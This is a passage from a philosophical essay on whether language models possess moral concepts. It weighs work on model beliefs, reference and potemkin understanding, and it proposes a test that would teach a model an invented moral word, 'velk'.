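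But a sceptic can weaken the evidence without finding such a feature. The knife would be weaker evidence against Jones if we had found him on a film set, where people often carry knives as props. Similarly, developers trained the model to produce the sentences that people with beliefs produce, so it would probably sound as if it had beliefs whether or not it did.

Lederman and Mahowald develop the opposite view, on which a model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press and has no beliefs. Its sentences have meaning only in the way photocopies do. If a loose page from a biography of Shakespeare blew into a faulty photocopier, the copies would still be about Shakespeare. Sentences that nobody has written before can inherit meaning too. Their words get their meaning from earlier uses, and the whole sentence is meaningful because the model is sensitive to what makes text intelligible.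 On this view, a model can produce a true sentence condemning cruelty without possessing the concept of cruelty, even nominally.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model couldn't have copied that use. They doubt that the raters, the developers, the user or the reader could have given the name its reference. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random text generator had produced the request. It is simpler to say that the model intended the name to refer to him.

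For interpretationists, that simplicity is a reason to think the model really has the intention. They hold, roughly, that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if these states explain its behaviour well. On this view, an apple has no desire to fall, because gravity explains its fall at least as simply and better predicts what it would do in other circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who takes interpretationism seriously should become more confident that models have attitudes. Their argument depends on models being able to do such tasks reliably, which one example doesn't establish.

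A moral belief has to explain more than how a model uses one invented name. If a model believes that promises create reasons, it should count a promise as a reason in new stories, however the user words the question. If its verdict changed whenever the story switched from "he" to "I", the supposed belief would explain very little about its answers.

A model might also fall between having real beliefs and having none, if we are right to attribute beliefs to it only in the way we attribute them to a dog. Bealer counts this as nominal possession too. A model therefore has moral concepts nominally if its beliefs are real or if we are merely right to attribute them, and it lacks the concepts if, like a library, it has no beliefs. The difference between real and attributed beliefs matters for full possession, because Bealer denies that anyone who has a concept only by attribution possesses it fully.

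### Do its moral words refer to anything?

Even if a model has no beliefs, its word "wrong" might still mean what ours does. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer the worry that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words are supposed to be about. In their example, which is of a kind Burge and Putnam made familiar, a logic student named Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because its history leads back, through other speakers, to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything, because their marks have no such history.

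The text in a model's training data has a history of this kind, so the model's words may refer even if it can't trace that history. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Belonging might require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They also mention an earlier view that such arguments work for chatbots but not for bare language models. A program with a task such as diagnosing patients arguably has to represent rashes and headaches, while a program that only continues text may need to represent only words.

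*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that an appeal to history may make reference look "too thin", as if it were only a line from the model's output through its training data to some object.

 

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* also reports an argument by Koch that models inherit reference from their training data, at least for proper names and terms that depend on standard samples. "Wrong" is not obviously either kind of word. If wrongness has no effects on anyone, as some non-naturalists think, no causal chain leads back to it from the model's word or from ours. But most people, like the model, learned "wrong" from other speakers, and whatever connects those speakers' word to wrongness could connect the model's word to it too. A model's isolation from the world may even matter less for "wrong" than for "apple", because people can't smell wrongness as they can an apple. Mandelkern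 and Linzen point out that models should be good at learning how words are connected with one another, and much of what people know about wrongness involves its connections with blame, excuses and promises.

It is harder to say whose word the model has learned. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave its words without a definite reference. If inquisitors and slaveholders meant wrongness by "wrong" and had false views about it, their writings do not change what the word means. If some of them had a different concept, like the anti-moralist's "wrong-anti", it might be indefinite which of the two concepts the model's word expresses. Cappelen and Dever take seriously the idea that models have beliefs whose contents people can't share. A model that used "wrong" to express such a content would be thinking about something other than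 wrongness, so it would not be misunderstanding wrongness.

### Does anything seem wrong to a model?

Full possession of a concept requires the possibility of intuitions, which Bealer takes to be conscious episodes. Showing that a language model has real beliefs does not show that it can have intuitions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that Cappelen and Dever's broad defence of minds in language models is neutral about consciousness. Someone could therefore accept that a model believes humiliation is wrong and still think that nothing has ever seemed wrong to it.

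A model that isn't conscious now might still pass, because Bealer asks only what is possible for the thinker or for a counterpart in the same epistemic situation. People who think consciousness depends on how a system is organized may say that the model could have intuitions if it were suitably improved. People who think consciousness requires a living body will say that no improvement could give the model intuitions without turning it into something else. A conscious counterpart wouldn't help either, since a being to whom things seem true is hardly in the same epistemic situation as one to which nothing seems any way. If consciousness does require a living body, the model's way of understanding lacks categorial completeness, however good its answers are.

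Setting consciousness aside, we can also ask whether anything in a model plays the role of an intuition. Bealer notes that false appeals to authority can get a person to believe almost anything, at least briefly, but that intuitions are collectively more resistant. Researchers could test for this difference by telling a model that a panel of eminent philosophers has proved that humiliating people for fun is permissible. If the model then approved of new cases of humiliation, its verdicts would behave like beliefs. If it accepted the panel's conclusion but still condemned the new cases, it would be a little like the logician to whom the naive truth schema still seems true. However, developers can train a model to resist such appeals, so resistance alone would be weak evidence of anything like an intuition.

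A model's moral verdicts all come from text, so they may instead resemble the rote beliefs of Bealer's trusting reader. This depends on whether what the model learned guides its verdicts about new cases, so it is useful to compare how well the model explains a concept with how well it applies it. Learning from text doesn't settle the question, because children also learn about promises largely from what people tell them.

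### Explaining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands something. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get all her haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose her mistake.

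Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let *g* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if any human interpretation that agrees with *g* on everything in *S* agrees with *g* everywhere, and no smaller part of *S* guarantees this. A model might agree with *g* on all of *S* and still go wrong elsewhere, because it might misunderstand the concept in a way that no human would. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

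Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could apply concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

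A rote learner might well produce results like these. But writing and editing also take skill, which someone can lack while still understanding the concept, as Bealer said of the uncoordinated basketball coach. Classification comes closest to his test because it requires a verdict on a case. The models gave a smaller share of wrong answers on classification than on writing and editing, though they could also get half the answers right by guessing. GPT-4o judged its own rhyme correctly.

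In another experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked them separately whether it was an example. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (an incoherence score of 0.22, which is again double the rate). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, a model built to reason before answering. Burge's patient made his mistake consistently, whereas a model that contradicts itself may have no settled answer.

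In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate here but was the second most incoherent model in the previous experiment, so no single score measures how well these models understood the concepts.

None of the 32 concepts was moral. Mancoridis and colleagues did not report how often people who can define the concepts fail the same tasks, although they give examples of mistakes that they think such people would not make. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so we should not treat the failure rates as estimates for current models. Whatever the rates, if a model can misunderstand promising in ways that people don't, its excellent explanation of promising is weaker evidence about its other verdicts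 than the same explanation from a person would be.

This also affects the case for real beliefs. Cappelen and Dever defend inferring knowledge from correct answers by pointing out that we do so when we test students. The potemkin study suggests that this inference is safer with students than with models. But Cappelen and Dever are right that poor performance doesn't show that a mind is absent. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. A child who misuses "promise" can still have beliefs about promises. The models' errors therefore count mainly against full possession, and much less against nominal possession.

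### Applying Bealer's three conditions

Suppose that a model's considered verdicts can stand in for intuitions. Its way of understanding wrongness has correctness only if nobody who understood wrongness in that way could settle permanently on a false answer. There is some reason to doubt that it meets this condition. Lederman and Mahowald think a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, and a model trained only on texts that praised humiliation would presumably praise it too. Better prediction would not remove the error, because a model that became better at predicting a slaveholder's letters would reproduce his moral mistakes more accurately. Getting better at prediction is therefore not the same as thinking better in Bealer's sense.

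People brought up to praise humiliation would probably praise it too, at least at first. Bealer would expect reflection to correct them if they understood wrongness. A model can also compare its verdicts, look for a theory that fits them and test the theory on new cases. Its training text contains many of the arguments that led people to give up their mistakes. Correctness fails only if some error could survive every possible improvement of this kind, and an experiment can try only a few such improvements.

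Categorial completeness requires that the model could settle what wrongness is. A model can defend a utilitarian theory to one user and Kant's theory to the next. A good lecturer can do this too, but she may have a view of her own that would survive further thought. If a model's final verdict depended on how each conversation began, and further reasoning never changed this, it could not settle the question. Its understanding would be like that of a mathematician who shifts among related concepts of a set.

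Fully understanding some concepts may also require having certain feelings. Cappelen and Dever think the fact that models are never hungry matters little to how we should treat them. It would matter more to whether a model fully understands what hunger feels like. If the concept of humiliation includes what it is like to be humiliated, a model that feels nothing may be like Mary before she sees red. It could still know that humiliation hurts people, and that may be enough for it to judge that humiliating them is wrong.

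Noncategorial completeness looks easier to satisfy. A model must be able to believe further truths about promises while understanding promises as it did before. If it has beliefs at all, it can presumably acquire some from what a user tells it during a conversation, without any change to the numbers in the network. It is less clear whether its understanding stays the same when developers retrain it on new text and those numbers change.

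### Does retraining improve the same understanding?

For Bealer, an improvement counts only if the thinker still understands the question in the same mode. Suppose a retrained model no longer thinks a promise extracted by a threat is binding. We can't tell from the changed verdict alone whether the model reasoned better about promises as it already understood them or the training replaced its old understanding with a new one.

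Developers can investigate this in a way that is impossible with people, because they can keep a copy of the old model. They could give the old model the new model's reasons for its verdict and let it think about them. If it came to accept the new verdict and could extend it to similar cases, the improvement was probably within reach of its original understanding. They would also have to give it bad arguments for false conclusions, to check that it doesn't simply agree with every argument.

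A larger model trained from scratch is weaker evidence of what the smaller one understands. It is a different thinker, and it is not obviously a counterpart in the same epistemic situation, because it has learned from different text or learned more from the same text.

Letting one model reason for longer is closer to what Bealer means by improving a thinker's cognitive conditions. The results of Mancoridis and colleagues allow a rough comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, because the developer trained R1 to reason at length before answering. R1 misclassified 23.5% of examples and V3 28.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. R1 did worse at editing, failing 52% of the tasks to V3's 36%. Because R1 also had different training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

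### Teaching a model a new moral word

A better test would follow the multigon example and teach a model a new moral word only through use, so that the model couldn't repeat what people had already written about it. The nearest precedent is the request that produced "Marion Starlight", but there the model invented a name for someone people already talk about.

Suppose researchers write 200 short stories in which characters call certain acts "velk". They never define the word, but they intend it to mean breaking a promise that one was morally bound to keep. Most of the stories involve ordinary broken promises, such as failing to return a ladder. In a few, someone breaks a promise to set fire to a shop or to humiliate a colleague, and the other characters deny that this was velk. Without those few stories, the word might mean breaking any promise, and even a person who fully understood promising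 could not tell which meaning the researchers intended.

The researchers then ask about kinds of promises that the stories left out. For example, is it velk if a woman promises a mugger that she will bring him more money tomorrow, and then stays at home? The model should also write new examples and explain the word, to show whether its explanation fits its verdicts. The researchers should repeat the questions in different words and in fresh conversations. To look for something like a priori stability, they could give the model more time to reason, introduce new concepts and check whether its answers still change. They should also teach the word to a group of people, to find out which mistakes only models make.

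If the model did well, it would have learned a moral distinction from examples and applied it to new cases, which a rote learner could not do. It might still have translated "velk" into familiar words and recalled what philosophers have written about promises made under threat, so the researchers should include cases that few people have discussed. Even a perfect score would not show that the model was conscious or that its answers would survive every improvement. Explaining the word correctly but applying it badly would be evidence of potemkin understanding.

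Scoring the test is harder than designing it. The woman's act is velk only if her promise to the mugger was morally binding, so whoever marks the answer has to know whether it was. If researchers mark the answers by their own intuitions, they measure how often the model agrees with them. Suppose the model agrees with them on 34 of 40 yes-or-no questions, and they are wrong about eight of the 40. The model could be right about as many as 38 questions, if all six of its disagreements are on questions the researchers got wrong, or as few as 26, if it shares all eight of their mistakes. The lower figure is a serious possibility because the model learned from text by people like the researchers and may share their mistakes.

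The researchers could use only moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as the fixed point about humiliation. But the model's training data probably contains those claims many times, and an error theorist would reject the marking scheme. Or the researchers could state the relevant moral principle in the story, for instance that threats cancel promises. The answers would then follow from the principle, so the researchers could mark them without settling any moral dispute. This would test whether the model can learn a concept and reason with it, but not whether its moral verdicts are true. To test that, the researchers need to know the moral facts independently of the model's answers, and preferably of the opinions it learned from.

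### How the main views would classify it

On Fodor's view, the model has the concept of wrongness if it can think about wrongness as such, however many mistakes it makes about promises, but not if it merely arranges words.

On Williamson's view, the model fully understands "wrong" if it takes a full part in the practice of using moral words, even if it rejects every moral truism. It talks fluently with many people about right and wrong, which is a good reason to say that it does take part, unless taking part requires beliefs. But this kind of understanding would give us no particular reason to trust its verdicts.

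Peacocke would look for an implicit conception behind the model's judgements. If a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it, that counts against a single conception guiding both its definition and its judgements, although some other failure may have caused the mistake. His view gives researchers a reason to study the model's internal processing as well as its answers.

Audi's account of adequate understanding is the easiest to test on a model, because a model could show all the abilities he asks for in the test with "velk". Whether it would then be justified in believing anything depends on whether it has, or could have, beliefs. Boghossian would add that understanding a moral sentence is not enough to justify believing it. If a model has no intuitions, its moral beliefs would need other support, perhaps the testimony of the people who wrote its training text.

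On Huemer's view, if nothing seems true to a model, it has no intuitions that an adequate grasp of wrongness could make reliable. Its answers might still be reliable, as a reference book's can be, if the people who wrote its training text were reliable and training preserved what they got right.

Bealer's view sets the highest standard. A model may well possess moral concepts nominally, either because it has real beliefs involving them or because it is correct to describe it as having beliefs like ours. To possess them determinately, it or a counterpart would also have to be capable of conscious intuitions that settled moral questions correctly and permanently. Nobody has shown that any model meets this standard, and good answers to moral questions would not be enough to show it.
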